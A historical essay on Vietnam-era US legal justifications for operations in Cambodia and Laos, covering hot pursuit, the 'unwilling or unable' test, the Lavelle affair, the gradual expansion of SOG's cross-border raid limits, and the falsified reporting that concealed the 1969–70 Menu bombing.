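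The ambiguity caused trouble within weeks. American and South Vietnamese troops came under heavy fire from a South Vietnamese village that had Cambodian territory on nearly three sides. They took the village, and the Viet Cong withdrew into Cambodia, firing as they went. The allied soldiers ended up about 75 yards inside Cambodia. Sihanouk claimed that they had killed three Cambodians. Time reported that he had interpreted the communiqué as an absolute promise and was enraged. The State Department apologised but denied making such a promise, and said the crossing was unplanned and "occurred in the heat of battle".

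The telegram supports the American side of this argument, because it shows that the Cambodians asked for a guarantee and were refused one. The crossing also fitted Meeker's opinion closely, if the State Department's account of the fight was accurate. Yet Sihanouk's anger was consistent with what he had said on 3 January. He had promised not to shoot at Americans in pursuit, but he had never said they were welcome or that Cambodian deaths would not matter.

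In December 1968 the administration had a chance to offer a much softer assurance. French and Australian reports suggested that Cambodia would release captured Americans (the crew of a landing craft and perhaps a helicopter crewman) if Johnson sent a message saying he would do his best to avoid action in Cambodia. The State Department drafted a message but held it back, and Rusk (1968) explained why in *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in India*. Unusually large communist forces were gathering near the border and might attack towards Saigon. The United States would then face "the most difficult action decisions concerning Cambodia", and military action after a presidential assurance would worsen relations with Sihanouk.

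The secretary of state was protecting the credibility of an American promise, but he was also keeping open an option that Johnson had so far refused to use and that Nixon inherited a month later.

### Stevenson and "cannot or will not"

By the time John Stevenson, Meeker's successor, defended the 1970 ground operation in Cambodia, American aircraft had been secretly bombing the country for more than a year. Stevenson's test was whether the neutral state "cannot or will not" keep the enemy out. He still required that the action be necessary for self-defence and meet the Charter's standards, but he dropped Meeker's other two requirements, that the troops be in an engagement when they crossed and that Cambodia be complicit in the attacks.

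Stevenson relied instead on the weakness of the Cambodian state. Meeker's office had also mentioned the absence of neutral troops, but only as something that made crossing the border during a fight more necessary. In Stevenson's version, that weakness could justify an attack even when no fight was already under way.

Permission to cross the border had previously ended with each engagement, but now it lasted as long as Cambodia could not control its border. Bundy had reported in 1966 that Cambodia's army could not patrol the frontier, so the condition in Stevenson's test had been met for at least four years and would probably be met for the rest of the war. Under that test, US forces could cross to start a fight as well as to finish one, subject to whatever the United States judged necessary for its defence.

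The Justice Department treated the president's judgement similarly when it considered his powers under American law. William Rehnquist, then an assistant attorney general and later chief justice, wrote its opinion, *Presidential Authority to Permit Incursion Into Communist Sanctuaries* (1970). He relied partly on the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution of 1964, in which Congress supported "all necessary measures" to repel attacks on American forces. Rehnquist wrote that because Nixon had decided the Cambodian operation was such a measure, he had clear authority to order it. Rehnquist described the operation as limited in time and area, and did not address whether it was lawful under international law. He also left it to the president, who wanted to act, to decide whether the operation was necessary.

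### Did Stevenson invent the test?

Lawyers now usually call Stevenson's idea the "unwilling or unable" test. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's former national security adviser, used those words in 1979 to defend the administration's actions in Cambodia, and American governments have regularly relied on the test since.

Heller argues that the Nixon administration was the first to articulate the doctrine. He was correcting the scholar Mary Ellen O'Connell, who had traced it to the American defence of Israel's 1976 hostage rescue at Entebbe in Uganda. Cuddy similarly writes that the doctrine was "to a great extent, invented in 1970". By his account, Stevenson overturned, or at least heavily reinterpreted, the previous decade's official legal advice.

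Marty Lederman, a lawyer commenting on Heller's post, thinks the idea is much older. He pointed to a 1956 US Army field manual and to the *Caroline* incident of 1837, when a British force entered the United States and burned a steamer suspected of carrying arms to rebels in Canada. Stevenson had cited cases from the nineteenth century and both world wars, and legal texts going back to the eighteenth century. Lederman thinks the Charter did not displace the traditional conditions for self-defence, at least once an armed attack has occurred.

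He also objected to describing the "unwilling or unable" test as a justification for force. An attacked state must still show that it needs to use force on a third country's territory, and it cannot show this if the third country is willing and able to deal with the enemy itself. On this view, the test restricts self-defence because it adds to what the attacked state must prove.

Heller replied that the *Caroline* came more than a century before the Charter. He cited the legal scholar Tom Ruys, who holds that lawyers must test broad claims of self-defence against what states have done since 1945. He also accused Lederman of ignoring attribution, the question of whether the state whose territory is struck was responsible for the attack. Lederman answered that attribution had played little role.

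Lederman argues persuasively that the idea is old. But the *Caroline* is an awkward precedent for a planned offensive, because the American government of the day insisted on a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming" and left "no moment for deliberation". Heller and Cuddy have the stronger case on what changed in 1970. The American government had told its commanders for years that Cambodia's weakness did not make its territory a lawful target, and then it adopted the opposite view. Because the limit was self-imposed, this reversal removed it even if Stevenson had read the older law correctly.

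### Lavelle and "protective reaction"

In 1971 and 1972, a similar exception grew in the air war over North Vietnam, where the dispute was over what counted as an enemy attack.

When the United States stopped bombing North Vietnam in 1968, it believed the North had agreed not to fire on unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft. The North did fire on them, so the Americans sent fighter escorts, which could hit back at the air defences that had fired. They called this a "protective reaction strike". Later, American technicians developed a device that sounded a tone in the pilot's headset when a radar guiding missiles or guns locked on to his aircraft. The rules of engagement changed accordingly, and fighters south of the 20th parallel no longer had to wait for a shot. They could strike any missile or antiaircraft gun site that "fires at or is activated against" American aircraft flying missions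 over Laos or North Vietnam.

General John Lavelle took over the Seventh Air Force in July 1971. Late that year, the North Vietnamese linked their long-range radars to their missile sites. Missile crews then had to switch on their own radars only for an instant before firing, which gave pilots little or no warning. The North shot down two American aircraft in December, apparently in this way. Lavelle concluded that the defences were now "activated against" every American aircraft that flew over North Vietnam.

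Lavelle's reasoning had a serious technical basis. General Creighton Abrams, the American commander in Vietnam, warned his superiors in January 1972 that the tactic "effectively negates" the protection of the warning device. But Lavelle treated the condition as always satisfied, so it could no longer distinguish permitted strikes from forbidden ones. Pilots could plan a raid in advance and take the enemy's reaction for granted.

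On 23 January, fighters bombed the airfield at Dong Hoi to keep away a North Vietnamese jet that might threaten American bombers. A crew radioed that the enemy had not reacted. Lavelle, listening in the command post, said they could not report "no reaction". He later explained that he had meant the enemy's radars had reacted. His director of operations told the wing to report that the enemy had fired. The computer form offered four kinds of reaction, none of them radar activation, so the analysts chose antiaircraft fire. They did the same for later raids, while Lavelle received a separate, accurate account of each mission.

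An intelligence sergeant, Lonnie Franks, wrote to his senator about the false reports. The air force's inspector general found that Lavelle had ordered 28 unauthorized missions totaling 147 sorties. General John Ryan, the air force chief of staff, removed Lavelle, and the Senate Armed Services Committee voted 14 to 2 to retire him two ranks lower, as a major general.

Clodfelter (2026), in *Examining the Lavelle Affair 54 Years Later*, argues that Lavelle neither broke the rules of engagement nor falsified reports. The article appeared in *Joint Force Quarterly*, a journal of the National Defense University, but it is the personal view of a retired professor at the university's war college, not an official finding. Official opinion remains divided. In 2015, a committee under William Webster, a former FBI director, concluded that it could not call Lavelle's service in Vietnam honourable. In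 2016, an air force board recommended that he get his fourth star back. Congress followed the committee's view when it raised his retired rank by only one star in the defence act for 2025. Clodfelter objects that the committee did not examine important documents that were still classified.

His evidence that superiors encouraged Lavelle is strong. Lavelle said the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, told him it was a bad time to ask for new rules and that he should make maximum use of the ones he had. At a conference in December, an officer speaking for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, Admiral Thomas Moorer, urged commanders to apply the rules more aggressively. On 2 February 1972 Nixon told Laird and Moorer that he wanted protective reaction interpreted "very, very broadly". The next day he told the ambassador in Saigon, Ellsworth Bunker, that Abrams could hit missile sites, and added, "Do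 it, but don't say it." He would not give Abrams blanket authority because, he said, "It'll get out."

Nixon also received accurate summaries of most of the disputed raids, and nobody complained. The Defense Department's general counsel said that the attack on Dong Hoi was the only mission on which investigators could prove the enemy had not fired.

The claim that Lavelle broke no rules is harder to accept. Nixon's instructions in February could not have authorised the raids of November and January. On 5 January Lavelle bombed a radar at Moc Chau that had been directing North Vietnamese fighters. The Joint Chiefs sympathised with the reason but told Abrams that the raid broke the rules and should not be repeated. The written rule also named missile and gun sites, while some of the disputed raids hit runways. Lavelle did keep to some limits on targets, refusing to attack 60 tanks near the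 Demilitarized Zone because his authority covered only air defences.

The written rule stayed narrow while wider permission was given in private, so Nixon could have the strikes and then disown Lavelle, the commander who carried them out, when the raids came to light. He said publicly that Lavelle had exceeded his authority and that it was proper to remove him, though in private he called the affair "a bad rap" for Lavelle and told Kissinger that Laird had understood what he wanted.

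### After Vietnam

Since the Vietnam War, governments have described operations as "hot pursuit" even when there was no chase. On 1 March 2008 Colombian forces bombed a jungle camp in Ecuador and killed Raúl Reyes, the second-in-command of the FARC, a Colombian guerrilla army. Troops then crossed the border, collected his body and his laptop, and withdrew. President Álvaro Uribe called it hot pursuit, but evidence soon contradicted him by showing that the people in the camp had been asleep when the bombs fell. The operation was a cross-border raid, a planned and temporary entry into another state's territory. Ecuador and Venezuela sent troops to their borders with Colombia, and a regional summit later that month ended the crisis.

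Turkey's claims in northern Iraq are closer to the original idea, because some of its operations followed soon after an attack. World Politics Review's *Global Insider* reports that the Turkish government invoked hot pursuit when it sent hundreds of troops into Iraq after Kurdish militants attacked inside Turkey. Asked about the law, Geoffrey Corn, a law professor, began with the UN Charter's rule that states must respect each other's territory.

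During the American occupation of Iraq, some military experts wanted to raid suspected insurgent camps in Syria, but the Bush administration had so far refused to authorise this, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The writer Max Boot argued that international law recognised a right of hot pursuit and also held states liable for letting others launch attacks from their territory. This combined the name of the narrow exception with something like Stevenson's condition. Peter Danchin, another law professor, described the argument as an attempt to "twist the law of the sea doctrine into a self-defense idea".

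Lionel Beehner, who wrote the Council's article, later compiled a dataset of hot pursuit cases from 1975 to 2009 and studied Indian operations in Myanmar and Turkish ones in Iraq and Syria. He argues that armed forces tend to regard such operations as policing, while civilian leaders regard them as military action. He defines hot pursuit as "the use of military force by a state against a nonstate actor across borders". This definition is workable for a political scientist counting cross-border operations, but it does not require that anyone be fleeing or being chased.

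## Cross-border raids: enlarging a permission step by step

American commanders in Vietnam also wanted to send men into Laos and Cambodia when there was no enemy to chase. Neither the Protocol on Laos nor Meeker's narrow opinion on Cambodia allowed such raids. The Studies and Observations Group (SOG), a secret American command formed in 1964, carried them out. Its teams entered Laos from 1965 under the code name Shining Brass, later Prairie Fire, and Cambodia from 1967 as Daniel Boone, later Salem House.

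In *SOG*, Turkoly-Joczik puts SOG's ground reconnaissance branch at 2,000 to 2,500 Americans and 7,000 to 8,000 local troops. Most of the local troops came from South Vietnam's minorities, including the Montagnards, highland peoples who lived on both sides of the border.

### Laos, 1964 to 1969

At first, the rules banned almost all cross-border operations. According to *Cross-Border Operations in Laos*, part of a formerly top-secret study of SOG, the rules of February 1964 barred South Vietnamese units from crossing the Lao border, firing over it or pursuing anyone across it. No American could accompany a covert team into Laos or Cambodia.

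In March 1964 President Johnson approved a report by his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, that proposed hot pursuit into Laos and South Vietnamese ground operations there. Only operations by units larger than a battalion (roughly 500 men) would need Souvanna's consent. In May, however, the commanders received permission only for small patrols of local men to look for supply routes. Colonel Theodore Leonard, who had to organise them, told McNamara that he could not promise results without Americans. McNamara agreed, but said that Rusk, the secretary of state, did not want to expose Americans "in an area that they're not supposed to be in".

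In late June, five teams of eight Vietnamese parachuted into the jungle near Tchepone, a Lao town on the supply routes. Only five men came back. Turkoly-Joczik writes that this failure persuaded SOG that Americans had to lead the teams, and in September 1965 Washington authorised patrols of three Americans with six to eight Vietnamese.

Ambassador Sullivan agreed on condition that the patrols walk in. A captured American could then say that he had not known where the border was, or that the Viet Cong had seized him in South Vietnam and dragged him across. The officer who ran the patrols from Danang complained that 300 metres was a long way to go in a day in such terrain.

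The table gives the main changes that followed. A dash means no change that month.

| Date | Depth | Force and number of missions | Aircraft | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1964 | Selected areas near the border and east of Tchepone | Up to 100 local men, no Americans, fighting only in self-defence | Unmarked Vietnamese aircraft for resupply | Joint Chiefs, with State and Defense |
| Sept 1965 | Zone 20 km deep | Teams with American advisers | Teams enter on foot; aircraft may resupply or evacuate them | Air attaché in Vientiane approves air strike targets |
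| April 1966 | New boundary line further west | – | Helicopters may land teams up to 5 km inside | State and Defense |
| June 1966 | 10 km for raids | Raids by one platoon (about 40 men), lasting about five days | – | 48 hours' notice to the ambassador |
| July 1966 | 5 km strip added in the north | – | – | Embassy and Joint Chiefs |
| Sept 1966 | – | Three or four raids a month, a number the embassy and the Pacific command may change | Helicopters to 12 km | 24 hours' notice for scheduled targets |
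| Early 1967 | Northern sector enlarged | Up to three platoons in one operation, no monthly cap | Helicopters throughout the zone | Pacific command, if the ambassador concurs |
| Sept 1967 | Zone enlarged again | – | – | Joint Chiefs |
| April 1968 | – | A network of up to 60 local agents | Vietnamese helicopters for recruits | Embassy clears each recruiting mission |
| March 1969 | – | Teams of two or three North Vietnamese defectors | – | Embassies in Vientiane and Bangkok must concur |

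The platoon raids of June 1966 grew out of a request that General William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, made earlier that year. He asked for three battalions of Nungs, another of the minorities, to exploit what the teams found. Washington let him recruit them, but only to guard SOG's bases and attack targets on the South Vietnamese side of the border. The Joint Chiefs soon asked about using them in Laos, and Sullivan's embassy agreed to one platoon at a time. The decision to recruit the battalions, which had seemed to concern only South Vietnam, meant that a force already existed when the Joint Chiefs asked about Laos.

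The approval procedure loosened along with the distance limits. SOG sent its targets for the next month to the Pacific command and, once they were approved, only had to give a day's notice of each launch. Colonel Austin, who ran the ground operations, explained that "silence from CINCPAC [the Pacific commander] amounted to authority to proceed". An official who disliked a mission could no longer block it by withholding consent and had to act in time to stop it.

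SOG carried out five operations in Laos in the last two months of 1965, 310 in 1968 and 452 in 1969. Its losses also grew. Three Americans and 16 Vietnamese died in 1966, some of them on missions inside South Vietnam. In 1969, 19 Americans and 56 Vietnamese died in the Laos operations alone, and 199 Americans were wounded.

### Cambodia, 1967 to 1970

The Joint Chiefs of Staff asked McNamara to authorise ground patrols in Cambodia as part of a package that also included low-level photographic flights up to 75 nautical miles from the border. According to VHPA's *operation PROJECT DANIEL BOONE information*, a helicopter veterans' reference page, the command in Vietnam had orders from June 1966 to prepare such patrols but could not send them until May 1967, and then only into a small area in the far north-east.

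Some of the first rules appear in *Salem House Operations*. SOG could have at most three teams in Cambodia at once and run at most ten missions in any 30 days, and the teams could fight only to avoid capture. *MACV-SOG NVA on Trail*, a less reliable account, adds that they had to cross on foot without air support. There were few missions at first. MACSOG's *DANIEL BOONE WEEKLY AAR REPORTS FROM 29 JULY* (1967) lists two launches for the week from 29 July and three postponements because of the weather.

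| Date | Depth | Force and number of missions | Aircraft | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1967 | Small area in the north-east | Three teams at once, ten missions in 30 days | None, by one account | – |
| Oct–Nov 1967 | 20 km along the whole border | 30 missions a month | Helicopters to 10 km, on five missions a month | Southern zone (Bravo) needs approval target by target |
| Dec 1967 | – | – | Two flights by forward air controllers for each mission | Defense, with State's concurrence |
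| Oct 1968 | – | Teams may lay self-destructing mines | – | – |
| Dec 1968 | 30 km in the north (Zone Alpha) | Teams may take prisoners | No limit on helicopter landings once a target has approval | Notice of 48 hours replaces target approval in part of Bravo, renamed Charlie |
| 1970 | 200 m beyond the Mekong, on average 185 km from the border | – | – | – |

Sources disagree about who approved missions in Zone Bravo. VHPA says the president approved them case by case, but a State Department memorandum of December 1968 says the department and the Joint Chiefs did. The memorandum is the better evidence because its author was deciding whether to give up that power. The rule may have been stricter in 1967, however.

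Turkoly-Joczik counts 1,398 reconnaissance missions, 38 platoon-sized patrols and 12 multi-platoon operations by SOG in Cambodia from 1967 to April 1972. The rules in November 1967 had allowed no raiding platoons there, so this restriction did not last either.

### Requests that failed

In March 1967 Westmoreland proposed raising a guerrilla army among the hill tribes of southern Laos. Sullivan countered with a version in which the guerrillas would serve under the Lao army and no American would join them in ground combat. Westmoreland decided that a force he could not direct was not worth having, and dropped the plan in January 1968. Only the network of 60 agents remained. Sullivan questioned even the network, because SOG's teams were under orders to avoid contact with civilians. He accepted it only after the command agreed that Americans would not meet the recruits.

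A team of officers from the Joint Chiefs and the Pacific command reviewed the raids in November 1967. It called the three-platoon limit unrealistic and recommended sending battalions into Laos. It also wanted to use regular South Vietnamese battalions "sanitized as irregulars", which meant removing anything that identified them. Westmoreland's headquarters supported both ideas, but the Pacific commander rejected them.

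In a second review, Westmoreland's own staff thought the enemy was strong enough to justify using battalions but doubted that SOG's troops were good enough. They also objected to using helicopters that were needed for the ordinary war in South Vietnam. These practical worries may have kept the raids small as much as respect for Lao neutrality did. Texas Tech University's *Shining Brass/ Prairie Fire/ Phu Dung* states that three battalions eventually took part in larger missions in Laos. But in late 1967 SOG was using its battalions only in platoons, and its table for 1969 shows no company or battalion operations there.

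The cap applied to each operation separately, so commanders could still send in one force after another. In November and December 1968 they concentrated thirteen teams, four platoons and four companies on one suspected base area.

### Keeping the raids secret

The patrols of 1964 wore no uniforms. When Americans joined the teams, SOG kept their names on the rolls of the 5th Special Forces Group, an army unit that served openly in South Vietnam. Turkoly-Joczik reports that SOG often printed maps with the borders in the wrong place, so that a captured man could plausibly claim to be lost. Its policy was also to report Americans killed or wounded in Laos and Cambodia as casualties in South Vietnam.

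Congress's appropriations committees had received briefings on SOG's work and casualties since 1966, and its funding was in a classified line of the navy's budget. Officials deceived the rest of Congress and the public. In September 1970 ten Americans and 150 local troops went into Laos to lure North Vietnamese battalions into the open, where aircraft could bomb them. When *The New York Times* reported the raid the next month, it noted the Defense Department's denial: "There are no United States ground troops in Laos." Four months later officials admitted that reconnaissance teams operated there, "but only in an intelligence-gathering role".

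The American patrols in Laos were a concealed breach of the Protocol even when they only gathered intelligence.

But secrecy also restrained the raids. The November 1967 reviewers complained that the need for deniability had stopped SOG from using trained South Vietnamese regulars. If a ten-man patrol was lost, officials could say it had crossed the border by mistake, but nobody would have believed that about a battalion.

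### The ground operation of May and June 1970

The operation Nixon announced on 30 April 1970 was far larger than anything SOG had asked for. Vietnam War Commemoration's *Nixon Authorizes the Cambodian Incursion* puts the force at about 48,000 South Vietnamese and 32,000 American soldiers, sent with air support to attack the communist bases across the border. Nixon publicly defended the entry on the legal grounds that Stevenson then set out.

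In early May, with protests spreading at home, he also announced that American ground troops would go no more than about 20 miles (a little over 30 kilometres) into Cambodia and would be out by 30 June. They broadly kept to both limits. The limits did not apply to South Vietnamese troops, who went deeper and stayed longer, and American aircraft continued to bomb Cambodia after June.

By late June the two armies had inflicted more than 11,000 casualties and captured thousands of tons of supplies and food, according to Vietnam War Commemoration. Nearly 1,000 of their own soldiers had died, 338 of them American. North Vietnamese forces later reoccupied much of eastern Cambodia. Making the limit public was a military disadvantage here, because the communists knew how far to retreat and how long to wait.

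### How small steps add up

A limit can disappear without anyone deciding to abolish it. An official compares each request with what he has already allowed, and the difference is usually small. If he agrees, the new permission becomes the standard for the next request. After several rounds, the rules may allow something he would have refused at the start.

A good example is Bundy's memorandum on Zone Charlie, *Action Memorandum From the Assistant Secretary of State*. Bundy compared the Defense Department's proposal with the rules for the neighbouring zones and found one difference that mattered, the need for advance approval of targets. He was willing to give up that requirement because 48 hours was "normally time enough" to object. He did not discuss what the patrols meant for Cambodia's neutrality. The State Department had earlier refused to let the teams take prisoners, but General Earle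 Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had asked the defence secretary to raise the matter with Rusk. Bundy now conceded the point, partly because the Defense Department considered it important.

In *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Wheeler)*, Wheeler (1968) reasoned even more directly from one permission to the next. The teams in Cambodia had met the enemy on more than 80 per cent of their missions, and over half had needed an emergency rescue. Wheeler wanted artillery and jets to cover these rescues. He argued that because American forces could already use both against guns in Cambodia that fired into South Vietnam, using them to protect the teams "seems appropriate". This would extend a permission meant to protect soldiers on their own side of the border to men who were in Cambodia only because an earlier permission had allowed them to be sent there.

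The enemy's response to the raids helped make the old limits look inadequate and gave commanders further reasons to ask for wider ones. In the first months of the Laos patrols, the teams met thinly spread local guards and poorly armed platoons. By late 1967, after helicopters had begun landing teams deeper inside Laos, they faced lookouts on the likely landing zones, companies of North Vietnamese regulars and anti-aircraft guns. The reviewers concluded that platoon-sized forces were now too weak. North Vietnam had also moved some of its routes west, so Westmoreland's staff wanted to move the boundary west too.

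The helicopter rules in Laos fit this pattern best. They at first barred entry by helicopter, then allowed it up to five kilometres, then twelve, then throughout the zone, all within about a year. Gradual change can also be a sensible way to test a risky policy, provided that officials are prepared to reverse it. They had a chance to do that in October 1968, when losses rose and the command in Vietnam ordered a review of the raids in both countries, but two months later the zone in northern Cambodia was ten kilometres deeper.

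In March 1964 the Johnson administration approved, on paper, South Vietnamese operations in Laos of up to battalion size, a larger force than SOG could use for raids in 1969. Officials narrowed this broad policy when they had to carry it out and then restored parts of it, so the permission did not expand steadily from a total ban.

Some limits held for years. No battalion raided Laos under SOG, and the teams' limit in central and southern Cambodia stayed at 20 kilometres when the limit in the north rose to 30. Sullivan was most effective when he judged a request against the reason for the rule, as he did over contact with civilians, instead of by how much it added to the previous request.

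Publicity gave the limits of 1970 a different kind of protection. Nixon had stated them as a distance and a date, so reporters and members of Congress could see whether American units were still in Cambodia on 1 July. The protests and the coming rains also encouraged withdrawal, so publicity may not deserve all the credit. Reporters and Congress could not check SOG's own limits in this way. During the same operation, its reconnaissance teams received permission to go just beyond the Mekong, about six times as far from the border as Nixon's public limit. According to Turkoly-Joczik, they never got that far because their helicopters lacked the range.

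## Cambodia 1969: hiding a breach with false records

SOG hid its casualties in Laos and Cambodia by reporting them as losses in South Vietnam. From March 1969 the American military used the same method to hide a bombing campaign, code-named Operation Menu. For fourteen months B-52s bombed communist bases in Cambodia, while the air force recorded every strike in its statistics as being in South Vietnam.

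### The decision

The day after his inauguration in January 1969, Nixon asked General Wheeler to study a quarantine of Cambodia that would stop supplies from reaching the communist forces there. *Air War over South Vietnam*, an official air force history by Bernard Nalty, records that the Joint Chiefs showed little enthusiasm for a naval blockade and suggested trying to persuade Sihanouk to allow attacks on the bases in thinly populated areas.

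General Abrams then proposed using B-52s to bomb the main communist headquarters for the war in the South. He believed it was in the Fishhook, a part of Cambodia that juts into South Vietnam north-west of Saigon. Nixon worried about civilian casualties, but Abrams assured him that few Cambodians, if any, had access to the headquarters or the camps around it.

In late February, communist gunners fired rockets into Saigon while Nixon was touring Europe. He approved the bombing but cancelled it almost immediately, partly because he feared that protests would disrupt his tour. Abrams also wanted to resume limited air strikes on North Vietnam, but Nixon's civilian advisers ruled them out. Kissinger later wrote that none of them was willing to face the "domestic outburst" that would follow. Attacks on the Cambodian bases could apply some of the same military and diplomatic pressure, and Nixon thought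 he could keep them secret from the public.

Secretary of State William Rogers opposed the raids. Laird supported them but doubted they would stay secret. "I was all for hitting those targets in Cambodia, but I wanted it public," he said, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Shadow War in Cambodia* (2017).

Rockets hit Saigon again on 14 March. The next afternoon Kissinger telephoned Laird. The National Security Archive's *Telcon* (1969), the notes of the call, records Kissinger saying that the president wanted to order the attack and was counting on Laird to be firm if there was a meeting with Rogers. The meeting took place on 16 March and lasted two hours. The State Department Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* quotes Kissinger's memoirs, in which he wrote that Nixon "felt it necessary to pretend that the decision was still open". Afterwards Kissinger told Laird that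 the president had approved the bombing, "something he cannot ever avow".

In his memoirs, Kissinger explained the secrecy differently. He said the administration had meant to acknowledge the first strike as soon as Cambodia or North Vietnam reacted, and that neither protested. His remark to Laird is only a line in a telephone note, but it suggests that Nixon had ruled out any acknowledgement before the bombing began. Nixon's silence over the next four years is more consistent with the note than with the memoirs.

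### What the B-52s struck

The first raid, named Breakfast after a planning breakfast at the Pentagon, took place on 18 March. Nalty writes that 59 of 60 scheduled B-52s hit targets near the Fishhook and set off more than seventy secondary explosions, a sign of hits on stored ammunition or fuel. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that 48 aircraft were diverted into Cambodia. The figures may be compatible if the remaining bombers struck the South Vietnamese side of the border.

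The campaign expanded to six base areas, code-named Breakfast, Lunch, Snack, Dinner, Supper and Dessert. Four were in and around the Fishhook, Lunch was in the north where Cambodia, Laos and South Vietnam meet, and Supper lay between them. General Bruce Palmer, a senior army commander in Vietnam, called the names "tasteless".

American aircraft had already carried out strikes in Cambodia between 1965 and 1968, and by late 1968 commanders could use jets against guns there that fired into South Vietnam. Menu was much larger, and its targets were camps that could be bombed even if no one was firing from them.

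Most accounts put the total at about 3,800 sorties, close to the best figure of 3,875, which both Nalty and Air & Space Forces Magazine give. TIME's *The World* reported 3,630 in August 1973, while a Senate committee was still investigating, and Eisenberg (2024), in *This Is Not Frivolous, Mr. Chairman*, gives 3,695. Writers often put the tonnage at 108,823. Nalty says only that it exceeded 100,000 tons, but the exact figure is plausible because it averages about 28 tons for each of 3,875 sorties, close to the full load of the B-52s that flew from Guam.

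The military results were modest. Abrams believed the raids made the enemy spend time and labour dispersing supplies and building stronger bunkers. But the raids did not prevent a communist offensive in May 1969, and a year later American and South Vietnamese troops invaded some of the same bases.

### One mission, two sets of records

Each mission began with two requests from Abrams. One went through ordinary channels and asked for a B-52 strike on a target in South Vietnam near the Cambodian border. Staff officers reviewed and approved it like any other request, and gave it an identifying title and a time for the bombers to arrive. The other went over a special communications link and named the real target in Cambodia.

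The secret request went to the Pacific commander, Admiral John McCain, and then to the Joint Chiefs, who reviewed evidence that no Cambodian noncombatants lived near the target. Laird had to approve it next, and he might consult Nixon if the time or place was especially sensitive. The Joint Chiefs then alerted Strategic Air Command, which controlled the B-52s.

On Guam, General Alvan Gillem planned the raid under the title and time already assigned to the South Vietnamese target. His planners drew a route that took the bombers near this cover target on their way to Cambodia. The crews could bomb the cover target instead if the weather was bad or equipment failed.

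The crews attended a briefing for a raid on South Vietnam. Kissinger had suggested telling none of them where they were really going, but he learned that the pilots and navigators would see from their instruments that they had crossed the border. The division commander therefore personally told the pilots and navigators the real destination, which the other men on board did not know.

All the raids took place at night and relied on Combat Skyspot, in which radar operators on the ground guided a bomber to its target and signaled when to release the bombs. Commanders could therefore change the target after the briefing by giving the radar operators new coordinates. On the afternoon before a mission, a courier brought the new coordinates in a plain manila envelope to Major Hal Knight, who supervised the radar crews at Bien Hoa air base, near Saigon. Knight's men did the calculations and prepared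 the computer tapes, and that night they directed the bombers over the border.

A different radar site tracked the flight. Its technicians normally warned American aircraft that were about to enter Cambodian airspace, so an officer from the Seventh Air Force went there and told them not to.

After the drop, Knight telephoned an official in Saigon whose name he did not know and said, "The ball game is over." He burned every paper that showed the Cambodian coordinates, then filled in the usual report with the coordinates of the cover target. A routine message gave the hours flown, the fuel used and the bombs dropped. A separate message over a secure channel reported the real strike and the first estimate of damage.

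The military falsified only the location in the routine message, because supply officers needed accurate figures to replace the fuel, bombs and spare parts. The reports therefore still matched the stocks of bombs and fuel, which made the deception harder to detect.

### The people and checks it bypassed

Neither the air force's civilian head, Secretary Robert Seamans, nor its second most senior officer, the vice chief of staff, knew about Menu. Only a few people at each headquarters did. The clerks and statisticians who compiled the air force's totals worked from the routine messages, so they recorded the false locations in good faith. About one in five of the B-52 sorties they listed for South Vietnam in those months had bombed Cambodia.

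The air force also did not send its usual reconnaissance jets to photograph the damage, because too many people handled the film and might have discovered the secret by accident. Observation planes working for SOG provided about 70 per cent of the damage reports.

Congress depended on the same records. In March 1973 the Senate Armed Services Committee asked the Defense Department for its records of air operations in Cambodia, and the report it received mentioned no B-52 attacks before May 1970. The printed record of the committee's hearings that spring contains detailed monthly figures on the air war, according to a bibliography of the war that the historian Edwin Moise compiled for Clemson University. Moise adds that the committee was "somewhat annoyed" to learn soon afterwards how incomplete the figures were.

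The Pentagon later assured Congress that people who had no need to know "could not perceive a difference between Menu and any other sorties". This was meant as a defence, but it is also a good explanation of why routine oversight failed. An auditor who compared the cover request with the flight report would have found that they agreed. Discovering the bombing would have required a document from the closed channel or someone willing to talk.

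### Beecher's article and Knight's letter

The secret began to leak a week after the first raid, when Jack Walsh of United Press International wrote that Abrams was seeking permission to bomb the sanctuaries. On 9 May 1969 William Beecher reported in *The New York Times* that B-52s had recently raided bases in Cambodia and that Cambodia had not protested.

Other journalists did not pursue the story. Nalty suggests that the lack of official reaction may have discouraged them. Nixon and Kissinger were more interested in finding Beecher's source, and at their request the FBI tapped telephones without warrants. Eisenberg counts 13 officials and four journalists among those it wiretapped. One was Morton Halperin, an assistant to Kissinger, whose lawsuit over the wiretap reached the Supreme Court. Kastenberg, in *Fifty Years On*, a law review article, treats the administration's conduct as a sign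 that it doubted the bombing was legal. This is possible, but fear of protests would explain the wiretaps equally well.

B-52s had been bombing enemy sanctuaries in Cambodia for more than a year when Nixon announced the ground operation there on 30 April 1970. Yet he told the public that for five years "neither the United States nor South Vietnam has moved against these enemy sanctuaries", and said they had held back out of respect for a neutral country's territory.

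The campaign came to light because Knight objected to his part in it. He had questioned the false reports while serving at Bien Hoa, received two poor performance ratings, missed a promotion and resigned. In December 1972 he wrote to Senator William Proxmire, who passed the letter to Harold Hughes, a member of the Armed Services Committee. Hughes waited until 12 July 1973, when General George Brown came before the committee for confirmation as air force chief of staff. Brown had commanded the Seventh Air Force in 1969. Hughes asked him whether there had been air strikes in Cambodia before May 1970, and Brown asked for a closed session and said there had been.

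Four days later the new defence secretary, James Schlesinger, acknowledged the raids. Knight told the committee that he had helped falsify the records of at least two dozen missions. As in the Lavelle affair, the routine reports alone revealed nothing, and the investigation depended on a man who had handled them and written to a senator.

### Laird's denial and the November memorandum

The committee's hearings on the bombing ran from 16 July to 9 August 1973. The Pentagon conceded that officials at "higher levels" had authorised the procedures Knight described, including the destruction of documents. Laird, who had left office, admitted approving a separate reporting procedure, but said he had not authorised falsification and had not known that anyone was burning records. Kissinger called the falsification "deplorable" and denied that the White House had ordered it or known about it.

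The committee then released a top-secret memorandum of 20 November 1969, written by Wheeler and initialled by Laird. It proposed sending 41 B-52s against targets in Cambodia while others bombed cover targets in South Vietnam and Laos. The cover strikes would resemble normal operations and provide "a credible story for replies to press inquiries". TIME reported that the memorandum showed Laird had approved falsified reporting, although he continued to deny it.

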